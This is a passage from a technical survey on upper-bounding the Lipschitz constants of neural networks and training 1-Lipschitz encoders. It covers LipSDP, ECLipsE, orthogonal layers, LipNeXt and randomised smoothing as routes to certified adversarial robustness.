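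Exact methods exist for small networks. Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a 0-or-1 variable and lets a solver rule out many activation patterns at once. Branch-and-bound methods split the problem into pieces and discard any piece whose upper bound is below a slope already found elsewhere. Both can take exponential time. The best-known mixed-integer method, by Jordan and Dimakis (2020), measures changes by their largest absolute entry or by the sum of their absolute entries, so its constants cannot be used directly in Euclidean certificates. Exact values are most useful for very small models and for checking how tight the faster bounds are.

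### SeqLip: checking how neighbouring layers line up

In the same work, Virmaux and Scaman proposed SeqLip, which addresses misaligned directions. Any matrix acts as a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch by its singular values, then another rotation. SeqLip splits the network in the middle of each inner layer's stretch, so the pieces on either side each get the square root of every singular value. Each piece then contains one layer of activations with half a layer's stretch on either side. SeqLip finds the largest norm of each piece over all on/off patterns of its activations and multiplies these norms.

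A piece has a large norm only if one layer's strong output directions are also directions that the next layer stretches strongly. For the diagonal pair above, SeqLip gives the correct 0.3. However, it requires a search over patterns, and a layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ of them. A shortcut that misses the worst pattern may give a value too low for a certificate. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, left SeqLip out of their experiments because it is not a true upper bound. When they included it in a later comparison, it failed to finish within ten minutes on networks with five layers of 40 neurons.

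### LipSDP: using the limits on each slope

The product bound uses only the fact that an activation never enlarges a change. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid also never decrease when their input increases. Fazlyab and colleagues built LipSDP on this second property in 2019.

The two-neuron function f shows how it works. Suppose the input changes by t, and the two ReLU outputs change by a and c as a result. Both a and c lie between 0 and t, so a(t − a) ≥ 0 and c(t − c) ≥ 0. Now expand the right-hand side of

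t² − (a − c)² = 2a(t − a) + 2c(t − c) + (t − a − c)².

The two sides are equal, and no term on the right can be negative, so |a − c| ≤ |t|. The output never moves further than the input, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which is half the product bound.

LipSDP automates the search for such identities. For neuron i, let tᵢ be the change in its input and aᵢ the change in its output. LipSDP chooses a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for every hidden neuron (both were 2 in the example) and looks for the smallest L² such that

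L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − Σ λᵢ aᵢ(tᵢ − aᵢ)

is never negative, whatever the changes are. This expression is quadratic, so the condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising L² under that requirement is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist.

LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for each neuron. A faster version, LipSDP-Layer, uses one multiplier per layer, but its bound can be much looser. With a ReLU between diag(3, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 3), LipSDP-Neuron gives 0.3 and LipSDP-Layer gives about 4.5, because only separate multipliers can compensate for the rescaling of individual neurons. The original paper also proposed LipSDP-Network, which couples different neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani warn that a later counterexample showed its values are not always upper bounds, so only the other two are safe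 for certificates.

None of these versions uses the biases. LipSDP gives a bound of 1 for f even when b₁ = b₂ and f is constant, and at least 10⁶ for the network above whose output is always 0. According to Kuang and colleagues, ignoring the biases in ReLU and tanh networks can make the bound too large by a factor proportional to the width at each layer, so the error can grow exponentially with depth. The problem is worse for activations that both rise and fall. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, but a method that uses only the range of slopes cannot give a bound below 2.

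There is also a cheap middle course. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes loop transformation, which splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder with a smaller Lipschitz constant. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the second term has constant 1/2. For one hidden layer this gives

L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

The formula needs only spectral norms and never exceeds the product bound. For f it gives 0 + 1 = 1, which is as tight as LipSDP's bound. For the diagonal pair it gives 4.65, still far above 0.3.

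### ECLipsE: solving the programme layer by layer

LipSDP's matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, and the computation needed to solve the programme rises steeply with the matrix's size. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, the computation is proportional to n⁴m⁴ for n hidden layers of m neurons each, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 16. Their method, ECLipsE, splits the large matrix condition into one small condition per layer, which makes the computation proportional to nm⁴.

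It works by changing how distance is measured inside the network. After layer i, the squared size of a change Δ is ΔᵀM_iΔ for some matrix M_i. The first of these, M₀, is the identity, which gives ordinary squared distance at the input. ECLipsE then picks a diagonal matrix Λ_i of multipliers for each layer and sets

M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i.

As long as each M_i has only positive eigenvalues, a change measured by M_i after layer i is no larger than it was before the layer, measured by M_{i−1}. A change of size 1 at the input therefore has size at most 1 at the last hidden layer, measured by M_{K−1}. Converting this back to ordinary distance at the output gives the bound L without multiplying the layers' norms. L² is the largest eigenvalue of W_K M_{K−1}⁻¹ W_Kᵀ.

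For given multipliers, this chain of small conditions is equivalent to LipSDP's large one. The loss comes from choosing the multipliers in order, because each layer's choice depends on the next layer's weights but not on those of later layers. ECLipsE-Fast simplifies further by using a formula to set one multiplier per layer, so there is no optimisation problem to solve and the amount of computation falls to nm³. For the function f, the formula gives a multiplier of 1 and a bound of √2 ≈ 1.41, compared with 2 from the product bound and 1 from ECLipsE and LipSDP.

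### Local bounds: deleting neurons that cannot change state

None of the methods so far can detect a neuron that is always off, because they don't consider which values its input takes. Those values are much easier to determine near a given input x. Huang and colleagues (2021) compute a range for each neuron's input over a ball around x. If the whole range is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 throughout the ball, so they delete the neuron's row from the incoming weight matrix and its column from the outgoing one. These deletions never increase the matrices' norms.

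The two weight matrices in the function ReLU(10x₁ − 5) + ReLU(x₂ + 2) have spectral norms 10 and √2, giving a product bound of 14.1. Within a ball of radius 0.2 around the point (0.2, 0), x₁ is at most 0.4, so the first neuron's input is at most −1 and its output is always 0. Removing that neuron lowers the bound to 1 within the ball. If a downstream component tolerates a change of 0.15 in the output, the certified radius rises from about 0.011 to 0.15.

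A local certificate holds only inside its ball, so a tolerance of 0.5 would still give a certified radius of only 0.2. A ball of radius above 0.3 includes points where the first neuron is on, and the bound returns to 14.1. In a large ball, few neurons have a fixed state, so the local bound improves little on the global one. When the ball is very small, every neuron's state is usually fixed. The network is then linear throughout the ball, and one matrix norm gives the local constant exactly.

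Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combine this idea with their layer-by-layer method. At each layer, they have a bound on how fast each neuron's input can change. Multiplying this bound by the radius of the ball gives the range of that input, and the range gives tighter limits on the activation's slope, which they use for the next layer. This also helps with smooth activations such as tanh, which become nearly flat but never switch off completely. The method can bound any block of consecutive layers, or the effect of chosen inputs on chosen outputs, so it can bound an encoder separately from the rest of a model, or one feature separately from the others.

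### How much tighter, and on what networks?

Kuang and colleagues compared three upper bounds for a small ReLU classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The classifier has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs.

| Method | Upper bound on L | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 26.78 | not given |
| Product after the best rescaling found | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
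| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling alone achieves a little over half of ECLipsE's reduction in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues add that the remaining gap nearly disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser. For a fixed margin, reducing the bound from 26.78 to 17.88 enlarges every certified radius by 50%, which is worthwhile but not enough to make a useless certificate useful. Since all three figures are upper bounds, the comparison does not show how far 17.88 is from the true value.

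Kuang and colleagues cite much larger factors, about 10² from Zhang and colleagues (2018) and more than 10²⁰ from the LipSDP paper, but do not describe the networks. Depth could account for most of the difference, because a factor of 1.6 per layer exceeds 10²⁰ after 100 layers. The ECLipsE experiments fit this explanation. On random networks, the gap between the product and the tighter bounds grew with the number of layers. On three-layer MNIST networks, LipSDP and both versions of ECLipsE gave very similar values, so the faster version loses little tightness on a shallow network.

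The next table shows how each method's computation grows and the network sizes at which it succeeded or failed in the two papers by Xu and Sivaranjani. Widths are in neurons per layer.

| Method | Cost for n layers of width m | Sizes in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SeqLip | exponential in m | failed at 5 layers of width 40 (10-minute limit) |
| LipSDP-Neuron | n⁴m⁴ | failed at 30 layers of width 80 (15-minute limit) |
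| LipSDP-Layer | lower than LipSDP-Neuron | failed at 50 layers of width 80 (15-minute limit) |
| ECLipsE | nm⁴ | 100 layers of width 160; failed at 50 layers of width 300 (30-minute limit) |
| ECLipsE-Fast | nm³ | 50 layers of width 1,000 in 15.6 seconds |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | grows linearly with n | up to 70 layers and width 120 |

A common way to apply LipSDP to deeper networks is to cut them into blocks, bound each block, and multiply the results. The multiplication brings back part of the slack that LipSDP was meant to remove. The most accurate version of ECLipsE-Gen-Local gave bounds more than 10⁷ times smaller than those of LipSDP-Neuron with ten-layer blocks on a 40-layer random network, and more than 10⁹ times smaller on a 60-layer one. These ratios overstate the improvement in method, because the ECLipsE-Gen-Local bounds cover only a ball of radius 1 while the LipSDP-Neuron bounds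 cover all inputs, and the random networks happened to be very flat inside the ball.

The improvement is smaller on trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani trained an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, using a penalty on its slopes. Its product bound was 236. At 20 sampled images, the local bounds gave certified radii on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product bound.

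These last figures need checking before anyone relies on them, because the paper's formula for the range of slopes of ELU, the activation these networks use, is wrong. ELU curves smoothly towards a constant for negative inputs. Its slope there is γeˣ, where γ is the activation's scale parameter, and can be close to zero, but the formula gives the lowest slope as γ. A program that followed the formula could return bounds that are too small. The paper's general rule for finding the range of slopes is sound, and its separate tests with ReLU and leaky ReLU do not have this problem.

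Two more recent papers extend the semidefinite approach. Kuang and colleagues describe a method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler (October 2026) as an exponential-time algorithm built around a semidefinite programme, meant to reduce the errors that come from ignoring biases and inactive neurons. Kuang and colleagues give no network sizes for the method, but an exponential running time usually limits a method to small networks. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) study networks that control a physical system. They point out that replacing the network with a single number L discards information about how it interacts with the system. Their method keeps some of that information, and the size of the final condition depends only on the widths of the last two layers, so it does not grow with the network's depth.

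Image encoders remain far larger than any network in these tests. One could write a convolution as a dense layer and apply ECLipsE-Fast, as Xu and Sivaranjani suggest, but the 64-channel layer from the previous section would have a width of 200,704. If run time grows with the cube of the width, the 15.6 seconds for width 1,000 becomes about four years for 50 such layers. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) avoids the dense matrix by handling convolution and pooling layers directly. It treats the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system and applies the method to networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. None of these methods covers standard vision transformers, because they all assume fixed weight matrices and activations with bounded slopes, and self-attention has neither.

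## Can an encoder be trained so that its product bound is useful?

The previous section covered ways to find a better bound for a network that is already trained. The alternative is to keep the product bound, which is easy to compute, and train the network so that this bound is nearly exact. This approach now works for image classifiers with two billion parameters, though they are less accurate than ordinary ones.

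### Why orthogonal layers make the bound tight

Dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm makes the product bound 1, but it doesn't make the bound tight. The earlier pair diag(3, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 3) becomes diag(1, 0.033) and diag(0.033, 1), which together shrink every vector to 0.033 of its length. Six such pairs shrink differences by a factor of about 700 million. The margins shrink too, but the certificate still divides them by L = 1, so the certified radii are far too small.

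An orthogonal matrix has perpendicular columns of length 1, that is, WᵀW = I. All its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact for the linear part of the network at any depth. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some directions, but it can still preserve lengths in the others.

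### How to keep a layer orthogonal during training

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they impose the constraint in the loss, in a formula that produces the weights, or in the optimiser.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add the Frobenius-norm penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. If β and the step size are both 1/2, one step of gradient descent on the penalty alone changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Repeated steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. In real training the classification loss also pulls the weights away, so the singular values end up near 1 but not exactly 1. One still has to bound every layer's norm after training.

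Parameterisation gives exact orthogonality. Training adjusts an unconstrained square matrix θ, and a formula turns θ into the weights. The Cayley transform starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A, and sets

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Transposing W gives (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). The matrices I − A and I + A commute, so the factors of WᵀW cancel to leave I. For example, if θ has rows (4, 1) and (3, 2), then A has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), and W has rows (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1. W remains a rotation wherever gradient descent moves θ.

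The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, is orthogonal for a similar reason, since its transpose exp(−A) is its inverse. But a program has to stop the series somewhere. If A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix of norm √(1 + a⁴/4). For a = 2 the norm is 2.24, so the layer would no longer be 1-Lipschitz.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, raise this problem for an earlier layer type built on the truncated exponential. Their own layer, BRO, needs no approximation:

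W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to that span unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), W sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, −x₁). V can have far fewer columns than rows, which saves memory. For a convolution, the BRO and Cayley formulas apply to the small matrix at each spatial frequency. The layer therefore needs a Fourier transform and its inverse on every pass, even after training.

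Two parameterisations that need less computation guarantee a norm of at most 1 without exact orthogonality. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) divides each column i of θ by the square root of Σⱼ|θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ. For the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), θᵀθ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), so both columns are divided by √45, and the singular values become 1 and 1/3. The result is orthogonal only if the columns of θ were already perpendicular.

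The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, SLL, applies a similar rescaling inside a residual block:

x − 2W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix large enough that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. An ordinary residual block has the bound 1 + L_g, but this one has a constant of at most 1. In one dimension with W = T = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2 ReLU(x), whose slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x. In general, the block's matrix of slopes is symmetric with all its eigenvalues between −1 and 1.

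The last option is to change the optimiser. Each weight matrix W starts out orthogonal, and each update multiplies it by a small rotation, W ← W exp(Δ), where Δ comes from the gradient and satisfies Δᵀ = −Δ. W therefore stays orthogonal without a formula having to run inside the network. *LipNeXt* reduces the computation by using the fact that Δ is small in large models. When the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, the method drops every term of the exponential series after Δ²/2. By the formula above, such an update stretches no vector by more than about two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate, so the method replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data).

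The choice of method seems to matter more for memory and speed than for accuracy. Lai and colleagues put seven layer types into the same architecture and trained each on CIFAR-10 with extra generated images. Certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRO scored highest, and a penalty-based layer reached 78.1%. The comparison isn't quite even, because memory limits restricted three of the types to six or fewer backbone layers instead of twelve.

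### Why ReLU loses gradient norm

Orthogonal layers preserve the length of a change, but a ReLU that is off sets its part of the change to zero. If half the neurons are off and the change is spread evenly, its length falls by a factor of √2 at each layer, and by a factor of 64 over twelve layers. The product bound stays at 1 while the real slopes fall far below it. A certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the margin shrinks at the maximum rate all the way there, so a network with small slopes gets small certified radii.

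The absolute value function illustrates the difference between ReLU and MaxMin, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the incoming weights (1, −1) and the outgoing weights (1, 1) both have norm √2, and scaling both to norm 1 reduces the output to |x|/2. A MaxMin network avoids this loss. Its first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin sorts this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the dot product with (1/√2, −1/√2) gives |x|. Both sets of weights have norm 1. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so a small change keeps the same norm when it passes through MaxMin.

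Residual layers also solve the problem. The one-dimensional SLL block above is x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed set of inputs. They know of no such result for functions with vector outputs, which encoders produce.

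A function can preserve the length of small changes without preserving all distances. The absolute value, for example, sends 3 and −3 to the same number. An encoder needs to be able to bring distant inputs together in this way, since it has to give similar features to quite different photographs of the same object.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

With L = 1, a certificate at ε = 36/255 requires a margin of at least √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20. Ordinary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class, has no such threshold.

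Tsuzuku and colleagues add a required margin to training by shifting the scores before computing the loss. Brau and colleagues give an equivalent form, which subtracts √2 · L · ε from the correct class's score, so an image that only just reaches the required margin counts as a tie. A later version also divides the scores by a temperature. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is 0.4, which leaves 0.2 after the offset. At a temperature of 1, the correct class has a probability of 0.55 and training keeps enlarging the margin. At a temperature of 0.05, the probability is 0.98 and training nearly stops. Higher temperatures therefore raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

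Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, make certification part of classification. Their method, GloRo, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the highest that any other class could reach, relative to the winner, when the input moves by up to ε. If L is a Lipschitz bound on the whole score vector, this is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. For example, if the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.5 and L = 1, the extra class scores 1.92 at ε = 0.3, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.5 the extra class scores 2.21 and wins, so the prediction is not certified. Training uses a standard classification loss in which the extra class is never the right answer. Since the product bound is part of that class's score, training also reduces the bound where this lowers accuracy only slightly.

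This pressure makes the product bound much tighter. Leino and colleagues searched for the steepest slope of their trained networks, which gives a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. This lower bound was 83% of the product bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, replacing the product bound with the lower bound would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. No valid global bound can be smaller than the lower bound, so a tighter global bound could raise that network's certified accuracy by at most about six points.

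They also prove that global constants can, in principle, certify any finite set of points that local constants can. If local constants certify the points at radius ε, any two with different labels are more than 2ε apart. We can therefore draw a boundary more than ε from every point and use the distance to it as the score. This score has slope 1 except at a few creases, so its global constant certifies the same points. However, training may not find such a function.

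EMMA, a later loss, sets the offset according to how close each rival class is for the current image. Brau and colleagues describe this as requiring the full radius only against the class closest to displacing the prediction. Lai and colleagues address a different problem, that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the offset cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class. With β = 2, the factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.9, so images that already have large margins have little influence on the weights.

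On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, logit annealing raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284. On ImageNet, it accounts for more than half of the improvement over the older LiResNet in BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 35.3% for LiResNet to 36.6% with logit annealing, then to 37.1% with a change in pooling and 37.6% with BRO layers. On CIFAR-10, however, logit annealing lowered a medium-sized BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%, while raising clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

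### LipNeXt: two billion parameters with L = 1

Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks were small, partly because orthogonal convolutions are expensive. *LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, replaces the convolutions with shifts. Each block works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move one sixteenth of the channels one pixel up, another sixteenth down, and the same to the left and right. Pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one.
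4. Multiply by Rᵀ, then by a second orthogonal matrix, and add a bias.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

Every step has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. At the end, the network takes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions, which also has constant 1, and passes the result to the classifier. Without the shifts, the network cannot relate one position to another, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

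The shifts are motivated by a theorem in the paper that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves length only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. This is true when the image is at least about twice as wide as the kernel, as it usually is, but may fail for smaller images. For example, a 3×3 kernel whose only non-zero row is (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves length on a 3×3 image.

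The table gives the ImageNet results. The networks in the last column were trained separately for the larger radius, so no single network achieves both 57.0% and 22.4%.

| Model | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified, ε = 36/255 | Clean / certified, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
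| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At ε = 1, the improvement over LiResNet is large, at 8 points of certified accuracy and 22 points of clean accuracy. The larger LipNeXt has over twenty times as many parameters as the BRONet trained with generated images. At ε = 36/255, its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher but its certified accuracy is only 0.5 points higher, so most of the gain is in correct predictions without certificates.

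Both radii are small. On a 224×224 colour image, a perturbation of norm 1 spread evenly over every pixel value changes each one by about two thirds of a brightness step.

Widening the network raises certified accuracy more than deepening it. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes at ε = 1, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% at width 1,024 to 30.0% at width 4,096. Each doubling of the parameter count through extra width added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at width 2,048 added only 0.6 points.

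On the much smaller CIFAR-10, size alone stops helping at larger radii, and extra data makes more difference:

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million, generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

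Enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255. *LipNeXt* attributes such drops to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training set of the 256-million-parameter network raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so equal gains need more and more images as the dataset grows.

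### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Leino and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, having trained networks of the same layout with and without GloRo. On MNIST, GloRo lowered clean accuracy from 99.2% to 99.0% when they trained for ε = 0.3, and from 99.0% to 97.0% for ε = 1.58. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 77.0% for ε = 36/255. The drop on Tiny-ImageNet was just 0.4 points, but accuracy without GloRo was only 35.9%.

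The gap is wider on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, classifies roughly 76% of the test images correctly, while a LipNeXt about eighty times larger classifies 57.0% correctly.

A classifier can have L = 1 without this loss of accuracy, because dividing its scores by its Lipschitz constant gives L = 1 and leaves every prediction unchanged. Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with six methods under bounds from 10 to 100, and test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79%. Requiring large margins lowers accuracy more, as the two MNIST radii show. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet likewise falls from 57.0% to 41.0% when the training radius is about seven times larger. Limited capacity probably contributes too, since wider LipNeXt networks have higher clean accuracy at the same training radius.

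### Encoders trained without class labels

All the losses above need class labels, but many encoders are trained without them. An encoder trained only for stability would collapse to a constant, so the training task must also reward keeping information. Autoencoder training does this by having the network compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. To reconstruct a continuous family of images perfectly, the whole network must act as the identity on that family, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 1, and a limit of exactly 1 leaves no margin.

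Kuang and colleagues designed an activation for this situation, the quadrature nonlinearity, which replaces each number x with the pair (cos x, sin x). The slopes are −sin x and cos x, whose squares add to 1, so small changes keep their full length. The next layer takes a weighted sum of the cosines and sines, which makes biases unnecessary, because any shifted sine w sin(x + b) equals (w sin b) cos x + (w cos b) sin x. The earlier example sin(x) + sin(x + π) then has zero weight on both terms, so its product bound falls from 2 to the correct value of 0.

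The training loss includes a penalty equal to the product bound times a multiplier μ. Every 200 steps, the program multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so the penalty strengthens while the bound is above the target and weakens once it falls below.

The next table gives the mean squared reconstruction error per pixel, in thousandths, on the MNIST training images for different numbers of features. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the best possible linear method, and the Sandwich layer satisfies LipSDP's condition by construction.

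| Method | 8 features | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.87 | 27.29 | 17.24 | 9.29 | 4.29 |
| SLL | 37.87 | 27.30 | 17.25 | 9.29 | 4.27 |
| MaxMin | 37.87 | 27.29 | 17.24 | 9.28 | 4.27 |
| ReLU with the same penalty | 37.87 | 28.29 | 19.09 | 10.61 | 6.02 |
| Sandwich | 42.01 | 30.49 | 19.10 | 12.02 | 7.77 |
| Quadrature | 33.37 | 22.66 | 13.28 | 7.03 | 3.38 |

The quadrature network's error was 12–24% lower than PCA's, and it also had the lowest error on the test images. The other constrained networks matched PCA or did worse, so their nonlinear layers gave almost no benefit. The ReLU network was trained with the same penalty but didn't achieve the lower error, which suggests that the quadrature network's activation is responsible. MaxMin also preserves gradient norm, as the quadrature activation does, but it only matched PCA, so preserving gradient norm can't explain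 the result alone.

This result comes from one random seed on one dataset of small digits. The limit of 1 applies in a norm that each network learns along with its weights. The autoencoder computes U f(U⁻¹x), where U is a learned matrix and f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In Euclidean distance the guaranteed bound is ‖U‖ · ‖U⁻¹‖, which may be much larger than 1. PCA has a Euclidean constant of exactly 1, so the neural networks have some extra freedom in the comparison. Certifying the features themselves also requires a bound for the encoder alone.

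Another way to train without labels is to copy an existing encoder. Ghazanfari and colleagues did this for DreamSim, the image-similarity measure they had attacked, whose vision transformers have no useful Lipschitz bound. They built a 1-Lipschitz network called LipSim from SLL layers and trained it on ImageNet images to reproduce DreamSim's features. They then fine-tuned it on human judgements of which of two images looks more like a reference, using a loss that enlarges the margin between the two similarities. They wanted to remove the large jumps in DreamSim's output between nearly identical images, which LipSim cannot reproduce because it is 1-Lipschitz.

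LipSim's certificate needs features of length 1. LipSim shortens any vector longer than 1 to length 1 and leaves shorter ones alone, an operation with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Dividing every vector by its length would break the Lipschitz bound, because near zero a tiny change can reverse the result. If the features are too short, the system gives no answer. This never happened on the human-judgement dataset, partly because the network adds a fixed vector that lengthens the features, but an attacker might still cause it. The features must have a length of at least 1 + ε before the shortening to rule this out for perturbations up to ε.

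For this task, the general margin formula would divide the margin by 2. LipSim's certificate divides it by the distance between the candidates' features, which gives a radius four times as large if the features are 0.5 apart.

For search, *RetrievalGuard* (2022) gives a certificate for any encoder whose Lipschitz constant has a known bound L. Let d be the distance from the query's features to the nearest stored item with a wrong label, minus the distance to the nearest item with the right label. A perturbation of size ε changes each distance by at most Lε, so as long as ε is below d/(2L), the top result keeps the right label, though it may be a different item. If the nearest right item is 0.3 away, the nearest wrong one is 0.7 away and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.2.

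## How does randomised smoothing turn noise into a certified radius?

The bounds in the last three sections come from a network's weights. Randomised smoothing instead takes a vote among the base network's answers on noisy copies of the input. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so for any base network, the vote shares can change only slightly too.

Let f be a base network that returns a class label, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. The vote share of class c at input x is

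p_c(x) = P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The smoothed network returns the class with the largest share. To turn shares into a radius, we also need Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.841 becomes 1 and 0.977 becomes 2.

Suppose the winning class has share pA and the runner-up has share pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no perturbation smaller than

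R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

changes the smoothed network's label. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.977 and 0.023, the certified radius is 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1.

### The Lipschitz bound behind the formula

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the same radius from a Lipschitz bound. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be the average of h(x + η) over the noise. Their lemma states that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The proof has four steps:

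1. Write the noise as σZ, where Z is standard normal. The slope of ĥ in a direction u of length 1 is the average of h(x + σZ)(Z·u), divided by σ. Large values of h ahead of x in the direction u increase the slope, and large values behind x reduce it.
2. Fix the average p = ĥ(x) and look for the h with the steepest slope. It equals 1 on the noisy copies furthest ahead and 0 on the rest, with the cut-off at Z·u = −Φ⁻¹(p). Any other h with the same average has some of its weight behind the cut-off, and moving that weight ahead of it makes the slope steeper.
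3. For this steepest h, the slope works out as φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the normal density (the bell curve).
4. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is the slope of ĥ divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). It is therefore at most 1/σ.

To prove the theorem, let h be 1 where the base network returns class A and 0 elsewhere, so that ĥ is the vote share of A. A perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of any rival's share by at most ‖δ‖/σ. A's share therefore stays above every rival's as long as 2‖δ‖/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), which rearranges to ‖δ‖ < R.

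Smoothing therefore gives a Lipschitz certificate like the earlier ones, with transformed vote shares as the scores and 1/σ as the Lipschitz constant. The base network's weights affect the certificate only through the vote shares.

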